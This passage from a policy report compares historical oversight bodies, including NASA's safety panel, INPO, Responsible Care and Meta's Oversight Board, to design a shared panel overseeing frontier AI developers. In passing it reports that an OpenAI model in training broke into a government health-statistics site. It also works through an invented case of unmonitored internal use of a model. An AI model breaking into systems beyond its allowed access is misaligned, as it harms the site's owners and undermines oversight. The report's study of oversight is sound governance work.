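Starliner exposed another weakness in the panel's oversight. In its 2024 report the panel praised NASA's handling of the crisis and called the agency's commitment to safety "unshaken". A year later it criticised NASA for never having declared a mishap or close call, even though the spacecraft had partly lost control near the station. Investigators meanwhile heard from staff who had felt unable to object, which is the kind of problem the panel exists to detect. One told them, "I stopped speaking up because I knew I would be dismissed."

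The panel's two judgements are partly consistent. Its praise was largely for the decision to bring the astronauts home on another spacecraft, which was probably right, and even in 2024 it complained that NASA and Boeing were unclear about who decided what. But when the panel asked NASA's leaders about this before the flight, they assured it that everyone understood their responsibilities. A panel that learns mostly from briefings and interviews can miss what people are afraid to tell it.

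Some of the panel's warnings are meant mainly for Congress, which controls NASA's budget. In 2024 it warned that cuts could reduce the space station's ability to cope with emergencies. In its 2025 report it concluded that cuts had pushed the station "to the brink of safe operations". In *Chairman Babin Commends Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel's 2025 Annual Report*, the chairman of the House Science, Space, and Technology Committee thanked the panel for its work and called for stronger accountability. But Congress doesn't have to answer the panel point by point.

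### The nuclear board and the duty to respond

The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board has a stronger right to a response from the government. The Department of Energy owns the sites where the United States makes and stores its nuclear weapons materials, and pays contractors to run most of them. For decades, the department and its predecessors themselves supervised safety there. In 1988, Congress created the board as an independent panel of five experts, whom the president appoints and the Senate confirms. No more than three may belong to the same political party.

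The board may inspect sites, station its own staff there, hold hearings and demand documents. It cannot fine a contractor or shut a building. Its main tool is a formal recommendation to the Energy Secretary, who has a duty to respond, meaning that the Secretary must publicly accept or reject it and give reasons. The Atomic Energy Act lays down the steps:

1. The board sends the Secretary a draft and allows 30 days for comments.
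2. It then publishes the final recommendation in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, and invites comments from the public.
3. The Secretary has 45 days to accept or reject it, in whole or in part. The board can allow up to 45 more.
4. If the Secretary rejects any of it, the board has 30 days to reaffirm or revise the recommendation. The Secretary then has another 30 days to make a final decision, publish the reasons and report to Congress.
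5. If the Secretary accepts, the department has 90 days to produce a plan, with a possible extension of 45 days. It should normally finish the work within a year of delivering the plan, and must explain to Congress if it needs longer.

The Secretary can still refuse at the end of this process, but can't let the matter drop unnoticed or hear the contractor's objections in private and do nothing more.

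The department can accept a recommendation and still take many years to carry it out, as it did with Recommendation 94-1. When it stopped producing weapons material around the end of the Cold War, it left plutonium in unstable forms and spent nuclear fuel corroding in pools of water. In May 1994 the board asked it to deal with the most urgent hazards within two to three years, and the Secretary accepted that August. The department fell so far behind that the board issued a second recommendation on the remaining materials in January 2000. At Hanford in Washington State, workers removed the last of the spent fuel from two ageing pools near the Columbia River in 2004 but did not finish moving the radioactive sludge away from the river until 2019. The department's duty to respond to the board kept the delay on the public record.

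The board has also had to defend its access to information. In 2018 the department issued an order restricting what its staff and contractors could share with the board, and in December 2019 Congress responded by strengthening the board's legal rights. A panel without the backing of a legislature would have had to negotiate for access.

### Britain's verdicts on Huawei

The Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre opened in Banbury in 2010. Its engineers examined Huawei's products for weaknesses that an attacker could use against British telephone and internet networks. Huawei owned and funded the centre, but the staff were British nationals with government security clearance. After a parliamentary committee questioned this arrangement, the government created an oversight board in 2014. The head of the government's National Cyber Security Centre later chaired the board, and its members included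 officials, telecoms operators and Huawei executives. Outside auditors checked every year whether the centre was operating independently of Huawei's headquarters.

Although the supplier, Huawei, had seats on the board, the board's July 2018 report was critical. It gave "only limited assurance" that Britain had sufficiently managed the risks from Huawei's equipment. One reason was that the engineers could not confirm that the source code they had inspected was the same code that ran in the networks.

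In March 2019 the board reported that Huawei had made no material progress on the problems it had raised the year before. The criticism was specific enough for other engineers to understand. In one product, the centre had found 70 full copies of four versions of OpenSSL, common security software, which makes it very hard to be sure every copy is up to date. The cybersecurity agency blamed poor engineering and did not believe the Chinese state had caused the defects. Huawei had promised to spend $2 billion on improvements, but the board wanted evidence of results before it would express confidence in them.

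The operators kept buying from Huawei, although some limited where they used its equipment. In January 2020 the government decided to keep Huawei out of the most sensitive parts of the new 5G mobile networks and to cap its share of the rest at 35 per cent. The cybersecurity agency's advice drew on the board's findings about poor engineering. In July the government told operators to stop buying Huawei's 5G equipment after the end of that year and to remove what they had by the end of 2027.

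That ban was a response to American sanctions, not directly to the board's reports. The sanctions had cut Huawei off from American chip technology, and British officials concluded they could no longer be confident of managing the security of whatever Huawei used instead. The government could not rely on the operators' contracts to enforce the ban, so Parliament passed a law in 2021 that gave ministers the power to do so. Ministers issued legally binding instructions to the operators in October 2022.

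All three bodies had a mandate, guaranteed access, a regular report and a client who could act on it. No client is in a position to do the same with the frontier AI developers. Even with a client, action was often slow. NASA was reluctant to lose a second carrier, the Energy Department missed dates it had agreed to, and Britain's operators kept buying from a supplier even though annual reports described its faults.

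## Which features of such a panel survive without a client?

A shared panel overseeing rival AI developers could keep many features of a government panel. It could recruit experts, report on fixed dates and publish its findings, and the developers could promise to respond to them. They could also promise money and access to staff and records, though a developer that disliked the findings could withdraw either. The panel would lack the power that NASA has over Boeing through certificates and contracts.

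Meta has tried part of this with the Oversight Board, an outside panel it began setting up in 2019 to judge its decisions about what people may post on its social networks.

### Meta's Oversight Board

Users who have lost an appeal to Meta can take their case to the Oversight Board, and Meta can send it cases too. Under the board's charter (Oversight Board, 2023), its rulings on posts are binding, so Meta must restore or remove a post as the board decides unless that would break the law. The board may also recommend policy changes, which are advisory, but Meta must consider them and report publicly on what it did.

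Meta pays for the board through a trust. Under the founding agreement, Facebook's *Oversight Board Trust* (2019), the company cannot revoke the trust once it has put money in. Delaware law lets such a trust pursue a stated purpose with no time limit (Business Law Today, 2019).

*What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board* (Yoshino and Lemos, 2026) reports that by July 2026 the board had issued more than 200 binding decisions and more than 300 recommendations, and that Meta had adopted about 75 per cent of the recommendations in whole or in part. Yoshino and Lemos are both members of the board, and the 75 per cent is the board's own count, which treats small and large changes alike. Meta has not made some of the larger changes. After Brazil's election of October 2022, the board asked Meta to publish measures of how well its election protections work, but in 2026 Meta was still publishing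 only activity figures, such as the number of accounts it had removed (Oversight Board, 2026).

The board has had critics from the start. New America's *Facebook's Final Charter for Its Content Oversight Board Takes Encouraging Steps* (2019) criticized the charter for giving too little weight to transparency and accountability. Social Media Today's *Meta reaffirms funding for Oversight Board* notes that the board was meant to show how one independent body could oversee all the social networks, which never happened.

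### What could replace each feature

Suppose five frontier developers set up a joint panel. For each feature, the table shows what it depended on under a government client and the best substitute the five could probably agree on.

| Feature | With a government client | Among five rivals | As strong? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal mandate | A statute or government decision | A charter that all five sign | No, unless a law backs it |
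| Independent appointment | The client or the president chooses, within legal limits | Outsiders choose the first members, who then choose their successors | Possibly stronger |
| Secure funding | Mostly public budgets | Several years' money, paid in advance into a trust | Only for money already paid |
| Access to people and records | Contract or statute | A promise from each developer | No |
| Fixed reporting date | Statute or custom | The panel's own calendar | Yes |
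| Duty to respond | Statute, for the nuclear board | A promise to reply by a deadline | Nearly, while a developer stays |
| Continuity of membership | Fixed terms | Fixed, staggered terms | Yes, if developers don't hire the members away |
| Power to impose a remedy | The client withholds payment, certification or future work | Whatever each developer accepts in advance | No |

A charter is weaker than a statute partly because the companies that signed it can refuse to extend it. Any change to the Oversight Board's charter needs the agreement of Meta, a majority of the trustees and a majority of the board. Meta therefore can't cut the board's powers on its own, but it can block their expansion. The board has wanted to work with AI companies, which would require changes to its legal documents, but Meta had not moved forward with those changes by May 2026, according to *Meta is committing additional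 funding to keep its Oversight Board running* (Tolomia, 2026). If five developers each had a veto, the panel would probably be stuck with its original duties. A majority vote would work better, along with a rule that any developer that quits must keep cooperating for another year.

The charter should also let the panel choose its own subjects, because a timid panel might otherwise answer only the questions it is given. Meta replaced its American fact-checkers in 2025 with Community Notes, a system in which users add corrections to posts. When Meta planned to take the system abroad, it asked its Oversight Board only what to consider when deciding which countries to leave out, according to Engadget's *Meta asks the Oversight Board to weigh in (a little)*. In its reply, the board also asked for data on how well the system was working in the United States.

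A law such as the one Australia is planning could give a panel a firmer mandate. The Australian government has a new reason to want one, because in June 2026 an OpenAI model in training broke into a government health-statistics site. OpenAI told the government in September, through a general e-mail inbox that staff check once a day, according to The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt 'mandatory' AI safeguards* (2026). A panel backed only by a charter could hardly expect to be told sooner. But Piper Alderman notes that the Australian plan still has no start date and no threshold for which models it covers.

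### Choosing the members

Meta chose the Oversight Board's first co-chairs and then picked the other founding members with them. Since then the board has chosen its own new members, whom the trustees formally appoint. Under its bylaws (Oversight Board, 2025), the board can remove a member mid-term only for breaching the code of conduct, and only with a two-thirds vote and the trustees' consent. On paper this is more independent than how NASA chooses its own panel, but the weak point is that Meta appoints the trustees.

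Five developers could not simply copy this. If each appointed one member, the panel would consist of five company delegates. If they chose all the members jointly, each could block a rival's friends, but they might settle on people none of them feared. A safer method would be to agree once on a nominating committee of outsiders, perhaps from universities and scientific academies, and to have no say in appointments after that.

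Panel members should serve long enough to remember what a developer promised last time. In *What AI Labs Can Learn From Independent Agencies About Self-Regulation* (Caputo, 2024), Nicholas Caputo, a legal researcher at Oxford, recommends borrowing from independent government agencies such as the Federal Reserve, whose governors serve staggered 14-year terms and can be removed only for cause. He contrasts this with OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group at the time, whose members were appointed by the chief executive, rotated every year, and had no protection against removal. Yoshino and Lemos criticize Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of outsiders that appoints a majority of the company's directors, on similar grounds. Its trustees serve one-year terms, and shareholders keep some power to override them.

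Caputo was writing about safety teams inside a single company, but the protections he proposes would also suit a panel overseeing several. He concedes that American courts have grown hostile to such protections in government. Their rulings, however, concern the president's control over agencies and would not stop companies from writing the same protections into a charter.

A fourteen-year term is probably too long in a field that changes this fast. The Oversight Board's staggered three-year terms, renewable up to nine years in total, look more suitable. A member who hopes to work for a developer soon also has a reason to go easy on it, so the panel would need to bar members from joining any of the five developers for some time after leaving.

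### Paying for the panel

Meta's trust protects money that the company has already paid in. Apart from one narrow exception, nobody has to add any more.

The difference became important in April 2026, when Platformer's *Meta has discussed ending funding to the Oversight Board* reported that Meta had cut the board's funding significantly, had signalled further cuts in 2027 and 2028, and might stop paying after that. The board's staff were expecting layoffs. In May Meta added $13 million to keep the board running through 2028, according to CNA's *Meta commits $13 million in additional funding for oversight board until 2028*. In 2024 Meta had promised at least $30 million a year for three years.

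A year before the cuts became public, the board had publicly criticised Meta for "hastily" dismantling its American fact-checking. There is no evidence that Meta cut the board's funding in retaliation, and Platformer points out that the company was also saving money to build AI infrastructure. But the board's members can't rule out retaliation, and a panel that suspects its funder of punishing criticism may become more careful about what it writes.

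Having five funders would help the panel survive the loss of one. If it cost $30 million a year, each developer would pay $6 million, and if one withdrew, the other four could cover its share by paying another $1.5 million each. The greater danger is that all five lose interest together, perhaps after a report that embarrasses everyone. To guard against this, they could pay three years' costs in advance and top up the fund every year, so that a developer's refusal to pay would become obvious long before the money ran out.

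A permanent endowment would be safer still. The Federal Reserve has a similar arrangement, funding itself with interest from securities it owns. At a 4 per cent return, a panel that spends $30 million a year would need $750 million, or $150 million from each developer. For comparison, Meta has given the Oversight Board more than $280 million since it began, according to Tolomia. The developers would probably object, because they would lose their main way to restrain a panel they had come to dislike.

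### Access, publication and replies

A panel can test AI models and publish the results without anyone's permission. In July 2026 the Oversight Board released tests of ten models, including ones from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, xAI and Meta. The tests included requests for protest material and satire about various governments. Engadget's *The Oversight Board says leading AI models might be restricting free expression* reports that the models were less likely to help criticize governments that restrict speech. None of the companies had hired the board for the tests, and Meta, which funds the board, had no role in the research.

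But the board was testing models that the public can also use. The same method would reveal very little about how a developer trains a model or what its staff do with it before release. A panel needs people and records inside the company to learn that.

Meta promises the Oversight Board only the information that is "reasonably required" for a decision, subject to legal and privacy restrictions. It promises other support only as far as this is feasible and a reasonable use of its resources. In September 2026, as Meta prepared to test Community Notes in 16 Latin American countries, the board said it was still waiting for a report it had requested on how Meta would judge the risks in each country (Oversight Board, 2026). Meta had, however, followed the board's advice to test the system before expanding it.

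A panel over five rivals would face similar delays and have no legislature to strengthen its rights. It could publish a list of every request it made, with the date and the developer's answer. If four developers hand over their monitoring records within two weeks and the fifth takes six months, readers will see the delay and judge it for themselves.

Replies to recommendations could work in the same way. NASA's panel gets a reply to each recommendation only from NASA. A panel over five developers could put the same recommendation to all of them and print their replies side by side, so that a developer that rejected a recommendation its rivals had accepted would have to explain why. In this respect, the panel could do better than the government bodies it is modeled on. The deadline for replies should be short, however, because some AI models stay in the lead for less than the 45 days that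 the nuclear board allows.

The panel can largely control its own reporting date. It should report on all five developers on the same day, and the charter should let them check a draft for errors and secrets but not postpone the report.

### Can a company agree to be overruled?

The Oversight Board can impose a remedy even though it is neither a client nor a government, because Meta voluntarily made its decisions binding. But Meta kept that power narrow. The board can order Meta to restore a particular post, while Meta decides whether it is feasible to do the same for identical ones. When Mark Zuckerberg ended the American fact-checking programme, the board could criticise the decision but not reverse it.

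Meta loses almost nothing by restoring a post, but a developer that withdraws a frontier model could lose its lead. A developer might still accept binding rulings on a narrow question, such as whether it is monitoring its models as thoroughly as its own safety framework requires, but it is much less likely to let outsiders cancel a release.

Even a strong formal power may fail in practice. OpenAI's nonprofit board had the authority to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman, and did so on 17 November 2023, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. Within days he was reinstated and the board was being replaced. Caputo sees this as a reason to also protect safety teams lower in the company, and he still thinks outside regulation is necessary.

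### Ties, secrets and names

Conflicts of interest are harder to manage among rivals. At NASA, a panel member who used to work for Boeing could stay out of discussions about Boeing. On a panel over AI developers, a member with shares in one company would gain from a harsh report on any of the other four, so staying out of discussions about that one company would not be enough. Excluding everyone with any tie might leave too few experts. As a compromise, the panel could let people with ties explain the technology but allow only members without ties to vote on findings.

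The panel would also need to check for new ties every year. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, writing for the Council on Foreign Relations, raise a concern about "composition drift" on FINRA's board. Public representatives outnumber the industry's, but their interests may shift after they join. The people who manage the panel's money would need checking too. The chair of Meta's trust also sits on the board of Nvidia, according to the Oversight Board's *How We Are Governed*. That may not matter much for a panel that reviews social media posts, but it would matter a great deal for one that oversees AI developers, because Nvidia sells them chips.

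Developers would also worry about their secrets. Members of the Oversight Board may not disclose Meta's confidential information unless both Meta and the board agree. If five AI developers had that right, any of them could try to suppress an awkward finding by calling it confidential. The panel could usually avoid this by publishing the problem without the method. For example, it could report that "a third of internal sessions had no monitoring" without revealing anything a rival could copy.

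Some findings would be dangerous to publish, such as exactly how to make a model help with a cyberattack. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy expect an examining body to produce such findings quickly, and warn that a body with access to every developer's unreleased models would become a major target for spies. The panel could give dangerous findings to the developer and the government, and publish only that they exist and whether the developer has dealt with them.

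The panel would also have to decide whether to name companies. Developers would prefer totals, such as "one of the five does not monitor all internal use", and might be franker if they expected to stay anonymous. With only five companies, though, the anonymity would not last. The four that monitor all internal use could say so, which would identify the fifth. They would have good reason to, since the report would have cast suspicion on them too.

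The panel could name developers that fail to meet an agreed standard, but publish only totals for mistakes that developers report voluntarily, because a company that expects to be named will report fewer of them. It would still name a developer that had not fixed a reported mistake by an agreed date.

### One finding, followed twice

Suppose a panel discovers that a company's staff are using its newest AI model internally without full monitoring. (The case is invented.)

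Engineers at a NASA contractor are using the model to write software for a crew capsule. A panel member hears about it on a visit and asks who has checked the code. The panel sends NASA a formal recommendation, which goes on the public list. NASA tells the contractor it won't certify the capsule until the contractor has reviewed the code and started monitoring the model properly. The contractor can't earn its fee without the certificate, so it does both.

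The process can stall even here. The engineers may be afraid to mention the model. NASA may have bought the flights at a fixed price and have no right to inspect the contractor's internal tools. It may also need the capsule so badly that it accepts a plan to add monitoring later.

Suppose staff at one of the five developers use its model to write code and run experiments for the next model, and the monitoring software misses some of those sessions. The panel suspects this and asks for a list of internal uses and the matching logs. The developer may refuse on security grounds. The panel can then report the refusal but cannot confirm its suspicion. Even if an employee privately told the panel about the missed sessions, it would still need the logs to prove that they happened.

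If the developer cooperates, the panel sends it a draft of its finding to check. The developer objects that publishing the details would help attackers find the unmonitored sessions. The panel removes the details and publishes the rest on its usual date, naming the company and recommending that it stop the unmonitored use at once. Ten days later the developer replies that it accepts the recommendation and will extend the monitoring as soon as its engineers have built the tools. It has now done everything it promised to do, but its staff carry on using the model, and they may have finished training the next one by the time the panel reports again.

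At this point NASA would withhold the certificate. The panel could withhold only its approval, and the developer can train and sell models without that. The other four developers could expel the company from the scheme, but then the panel could no longer monitor the company it was most worried about. The company's own directors could stop the unmonitored use immediately if they were willing to overrule the managers who want the next model finished. Otherwise someone else, such as a large customer, an insurer, an investor or a government, would have to act on the report.

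## How have competitors in other industries overseen one another?

Chemical manufacturers, nuclear power companies, audit firms and internet companies have all let a shared body judge them, even though no common client required it. Some of these schemes seem to have changed how their members behaved, while others mostly gave members a way to answer critics. The results depended largely on what a company stood to lose if it joined and then did very little.

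### Why would a rival join?

Suppose five rival firms are each deciding whether to comply with a safety standard. To use invented figures, complying costs a firm 2. Each firm that complies makes the whole industry look safer, which is worth 1 to each of the five, including itself.

A firm that complies alone puts in 2 and gets 1 back, so it loses 1 and would rather not start. If all five firms comply, each puts in 2 and gets 5, for a net gain of 3. But if one firm then stops complying, it puts in nothing and still gets 4 from the others' efforts, so it gains 4 instead of 3.

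| Firms that comply | Result for each firm that complies | Result for each firm that does not |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | −1 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 3 |
| 4 | 2 | 4 |
| 5 | 3 | – |

Whatever the others do, a firm saves 2 by not complying and loses only 1. A penalty of more than 1 would make complying the better choice. With a penalty of 1.5, a firm that stops complying ends up with 2.5, when it would have had 3 by continuing to comply.

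A sixth firm that never joined gets 5 and pays nothing when the five members comply. It is a free rider, meaning a company that gains from the industry's good name or from others' restraint without bearing the cost. Any member that dislikes the penalty can leave and become a free rider too, which would get it 4. Expulsion, the usual threat in a voluntary scheme, is therefore no punishment here unless membership brings a private benefit worth more than 1, such as cheaper insurance. Jennifer Nash, who has studied trade associations' environmental codes, notes that companies can enjoy many of an association's benefits, such as its lobbying, without joining.

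A scheme can still begin without every firm. If three of the five firms comply, each gains 1, although the two that stay out gain 3 each. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic may be making a similar calculation in planning SAFA without Meta. A very large firm may even comply alone, if it has so much at stake that it benefits from its own good conduct even when no other firm complies. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) suggests that Du Pont was in this position in the American chemical industry.

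Chemical companies benefit from a shared reputation. They found in polls that people living more than a few miles from a plant did not distinguish one company from another, so an accident at one hurt them all. Lenox (2004) observes in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* that the whole industry often suffers when self-regulation fails. Each company therefore has reason to want a self-regulation scheme, but also to leave the hard work to others.

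Fear of regulation can supply the missing penalty. Suppose a legislature will impose rules that cost every firm 3 unless all five comply. A firm that drops out now ends up with 1 instead of the 3 it gets by complying, so it stays in. This works because each of the five knows that its own conduct will determine whether the rules are imposed, which hardly any firm would believe in an industry with a thousand firms.

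For self-policing to work, firms must also expect the legislature to act. When political opposition blocked American rules on toxic coal ash, electric utilities turned to a voluntary plan and the federal environmental agency stepped back. In 2008 an earthen dam in Tennessee gave way and released more than a billion gallons of ash. The U.S. national commission on the 2010 BP Deepwater Horizon oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico cited the case in its 2011 report as a warning against self-policing without government backing.

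The example leaves out direct competition for customers. If a firm that skips a precaution also takes business from its rivals, the penalty has to be larger.

### Responsible Care in the chemical industry

In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The American chemical industry was already unpopular, and the share of the public with a favourable opinion of it fell from 30 per cent in 1980 to 14 per cent in 1990. In 1989 its main trade association, now the American Chemistry Council, adopted Responsible Care, a programme that had begun in Canada, and required every member to take part.

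The programme had ten principles and six codes covering more than 100 management practices. These specified what procedures companies should have but let the companies decide what results to achieve. The pollution code, for example, called for "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" but set no amount. King and Lenox point out that a company could satisfy it by using less paper in its offices.

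Each company assessed its own progress every year and sent the association a report signed by its chief executive. No outsider had to check the report. The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the codes, but had not done so by the time King and Lenox wrote. One of its board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist".

#### Did members pollute less?

Since 1987 American factories above a certain size have had to report their releases of listed toxic chemicals to the federal government. King and Lenox used these reports to compare members of Responsible Care with other chemical companies. Their data covered 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. Only 130 of the firms were members in 1990, and 160 by 1996, but they were large and owned about a third of the plants.

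King and Lenox first weighted each chemical by its toxicity, because a pound of arsenic does more harm than a pound of isopropyl alcohol. They then estimated how much pollution to expect from a plant of a given size in a given branch of the industry, and scored each plant by how far its pollution was above or below that estimate. A company's score was the average for its plants, weighted by size. This let them compare how carefully companies operated, even when some made products that cause more pollution to produce.

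Companies that joined tended to be larger, better known and more dependent on chemicals, as one would expect if they were protecting a shared reputation. (King and Lenox measured how well known companies were by asking business students which names they recognised.) They also tended to pollute more than similar companies that stayed out. Companies with the worst pollution records may have gained the most from joining, because membership made them look no different from the others.

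After 1990 the members improved more slowly than non-members. The yearly change in pollution score differed by 0.045 between the two groups, compared with a typical yearly change of about 0.4. Total emissions showed a similar pattern. After the programme began, the yearly rate of reduction rose by about 11 percentage points for non-members and about 2 for members. King and Lenox suggest one possible explanation more favourable to the programme, that it drew critics' attention to the companies that had not joined.

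The evidence that membership itself did harm is weaker. When King and Lenox looked only at how companies changed after joining or leaving, the difference was no longer statistically significant. Few companies had switched, so this test could have missed a real effect. They concluded only that Responsible Care had probably not made its members improve faster.

Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, tried to separate the effect of the programme from the effect of which companies join it. If a company joins because it is finding pollution hard to reduce, the programme did not cause its slow progress afterwards. So they looked for things that would push a company to join without directly affecting the plant they were studying.

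Their earlier draft, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, gives the example of Dow Chemical. If local pressure forces Dow to clean up a plant in New Jersey, joining Responsible Care becomes cheaper for the whole company. But pressure in New Jersey gives Dow no direct reason to clean up a plant in Louisiana, so if that plant's pollution changes, the programme is a more likely cause. The method assumes that Dow doesn't carry the cleaner technology from one plant to the other.

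Gamper-Rabindran and Finger followed 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001 and found that membership raised toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 per cent relative to comparable plants outside the programme. The average plant was cutting its pollution by 4 per cent a year, so the increase equalled roughly four years of average reductions. Its exact size is uncertain. An earlier draft of the paper, which used a smaller sample and measured pollution per employee, found no reduction on average and increases of 7 to 9 per cent in only some of its tests. Neither version found the reduction the programme had promised.

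#### Fewer accidents, and a check that changed little

The same two researchers got a very different result for accidents. In *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013) estimate that Responsible Care prevented about three accidents a year for every 100 plants, a fall of 69.3 per cent. A second method, which matched members with similar non-members, gave a much smaller estimate of 0.66 accidents prevented per 100 plants, which was still worth $180 million a year in avoided losses.

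One plausible reason the programme reduced accidents but not pollution is that an explosion wrecks the company's own plant and kills its own workers, while most of the harm from routine pollution falls on other people. Companies may have used the shared advice where it also saved them money. If the same is true of AI, developers would probably cooperate better on protecting their models from theft than on dangers that mainly threaten outsiders.

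Responsible Care's obvious flaw seemed to be its lack of outside checks. Cunningham (1994), in *Policing Pollution*, had identified collective action problems and other weaknesses in the programme several years before King and Lenox published their figures. By 2002 the industry was changing the programme. A spokesman told the Duke Chronicle (*Fuqua study finds pollution problems*, 2002) that a modern management system had replaced the old codes and that a new security programme included third-party verification. From 2005 every member needed certification from an outside auditor.

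Third-party certification had little visible effect on emissions or accidents. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) compared emissions at 821 plants before and after the introduction of certification and found no statistically discernible difference. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) studied 1,136 plants and found no significant effect on accidents. These results don't rule out a small benefit, but they are evidence against the idea that adding an auditor is enough to fix a weak scheme.

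The auditors were probably checking the wrong thing, because they certified a company's management system, and a company can have an orderly system for managing pollution and still pollute. A poor certificate also had little effect on a company unless the association or an outsider was prepared to act on it.

The oil-spill commission viewed Responsible Care more favourably, citing an analysis that credits its success to executives of leading companies pressing laggards at industry meetings. That pressure was real but, judging by the pollution figures, probably too weak. Nuclear executives faced similar pressure, but it was based on much better information and carried more serious consequences.

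### The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations

In March 1979, part of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The presidential commission that investigated the accident wanted strict standards from the government, and it told the industry to set and police its own standards of excellence as well. That December, the companies that ran America's nuclear plants founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO).

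Nuclear power companies had good reason to hurry after Three Mile Island. Every company knew that another accident anywhere could close all their plants. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses reactors, could also shut any of them down.

INPO belongs to the companies it examines. Its board consists mainly of their chief executives, and each company pays according to how many reactors it has. According to an NRC document, the industry oversees INPO and has also given it the authority to press individual members to change. This arrangement could easily have made INPO timid, but the way it inspects plants and uses the results helped prevent that.

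#### From the inspection to the grade

The oil-spill commission described INPO's inspections as of around 2010, when 26 companies operated 104 reactors at 66 sites. INPO inspected each site every two years with a team of about 20 people. A third were permanent inspectors, and a third were on loan from the industry for 18 to 24 months. The rest came from other companies' plants for that one inspection, and nobody could inspect their own company.

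The team spent two weeks studying data from the plant and two weeks on site. It watched operators handle simulated emergencies and, where possible, real start-ups and shutdowns. It also looked at training, maintenance and how managers dealt with problems. The inspectors avoided checklists because INPO feared that plants would learn only to satisfy them. The team then spent another week or two writing the report and reviewing it with INPO's president. The plant had to say how it would address each problem, and INPO monitored poor performers more closely and arranged help from other plants.

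INPO borrowed inspectors from rival companies. They knew where to look for problems, and they brought good ideas back to their employers. INPO paid its own staff salaries that matched the industry's, and its 2010 budget was $99 million, a little under $1 million per reactor. Hassabis makes a similar case for industry funding of AI oversight.

At the end of the process, INPO gave the site a grade from 1, the best, to 5. Once a year, usually in November, INPO's president gathered the chief executives privately and read out every site's grade. Around 40 per cent of sites got a 1, and between 10 and 15 per cent got a 3 or 4. A chief executive whose site got a 4 had to explain it to the others immediately. A site with a 5 had to shut down, but none had received one since the late 1980s. At the dinner afterwards, INPO congratulated only the sites with a 1.

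This is more uncomfortable than replying to a report. The other chief executives understood what a 4 meant and knew that an accident at that plant could ruin them too. They could lend people to fix the problem, and they were well placed to recognise a poor excuse.

#### Insurance

INPO's grades had financial consequences as well as causing embarrassment. Nuclear companies insure their plants against damage, decontamination costs and interruptions through Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a mutual insurer that the industry owns. The insurer could visit INPO's office at least once a year to look at the grades, though it could not take copies away. It charged sites with the best grades lower premiums.

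The insurer also made it hard to leave INPO. A company had to be an active member, or promptly tell the insurer that it had left and show how it would get equivalent oversight. According to the oil-spill commission, no company had ever tried. If one had, the insurer's board would quickly have discussed removing its cover.

Insurance corresponds to the private benefit that makes expulsion a real threat in the five-firm example. A nuclear company that left INPO could not comfortably free-ride, because it would still own an expensive reactor and might have no insurance for it.

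#### Peach Bottom

INPO's hardest early case was Philadelphia Electric's Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania. *Incident Chronology at Peach Bottom Atomic Power Plant*, compiled by the campaign group Three Mile Island Alert, reports that INPO inspectors found "clear evidence of declining performance" there in December 1984 and called the problems longstanding. The following year an NRC inspector saw an operator dozing at the controls, but the NRC charged no safety violation.

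Philadelphia Electric's response did not satisfy INPO, which arranged more inspections and meetings and sent letters detailing its concerns. The NRC ordered the plant to shut down in March 1987, more than two years after INPO's finding. When the company submitted a plan to restart it, INPO convened a panel of industry figures, which condemned the plan as seriously flawed. Several of the company's top executives lost their jobs in 1988.

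The Peach Bottom case established INPO's reputation within the industry and also showed how much INPO needed the regulator, the NRC. INPO had recognised the problem early and pressed the company hard, but the plant kept running until the NRC acted.

#### Secrecy, with a regulator behind it

INPO does most of this work in secret. It shares a plant's assessment with the company's chief executive and site managers, and posts useful lessons for other plants on a private website without naming the plant involved. This probably makes staff more willing to talk about mistakes, but it also prevents people living near a reactor from finding out its grade.

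The secrecy is easier to accept because the NRC carries out its own inspections and publishes its findings. INPO also met the agency four times a year to discuss trends, and notified it of serious problems at particular plants. King and Lenox quote the political scientist Joseph Rees, who called the NRC the "regulatory gorilla in the closet". The arrangement continues, and the NRC's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2026) includes a part written by INPO on the industry's own safety work.

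#### How much did INPO achieve?

In the three decades after INPO's founding, American nuclear plants became more efficient and had far fewer automatic emergency shutdowns. The oil-spill commission also cited a sixfold fall in collective radiation accident rates since the 1980s, and concluded that INPO "does appear to have helped". INPO's Jeff Place, interviewed in the American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (2026), gives the companies' own staff most of the credit.

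Researchers measured the effect of Responsible Care by comparing members with non-members, but they can't do the same for INPO because every American nuclear operator belongs to it. INPO, the NRC's tighter oversight in the same years, and operators' financial incentive to reduce shutdowns could each explain part of the improvement.

Oversight of nuclear plants has also failed. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that leaking acid had eaten a large hole in the steel lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold the pressure. Both INPO and the NRC had been inspecting the plant for years. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, has criticised both organisations for not inspecting rigorously enough, and has questioned whether a body funded by the industry can be impartial.

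#### Could another industry copy it?

The oil-spill commission wanted oil companies to set up something like INPO, but saw obstacles. Nuclear plants stay in one place and use a few known designs, while drilling companies move between sites and use varied, changing technology. Drilling companies also feared that inspectors from a rival would learn their secrets and that cooperating on safety would expose them to claims under competition law. AI developers look more like oil companies than nuclear companies in all these respects.

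The commission insisted that the new body be separate from the American Petroleum Institute, which wrote the industry's technical standards and also lobbied for it. Industry representatives told the commission that the institute's safety standards had come to reflect the "lowest common denominator", a level almost every company could already meet. The government had copied many of those standards into its regulations. In March 2011 the industry created the Center for Offshore Safety within the institute.

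### The Public Oversight Board for audit firms

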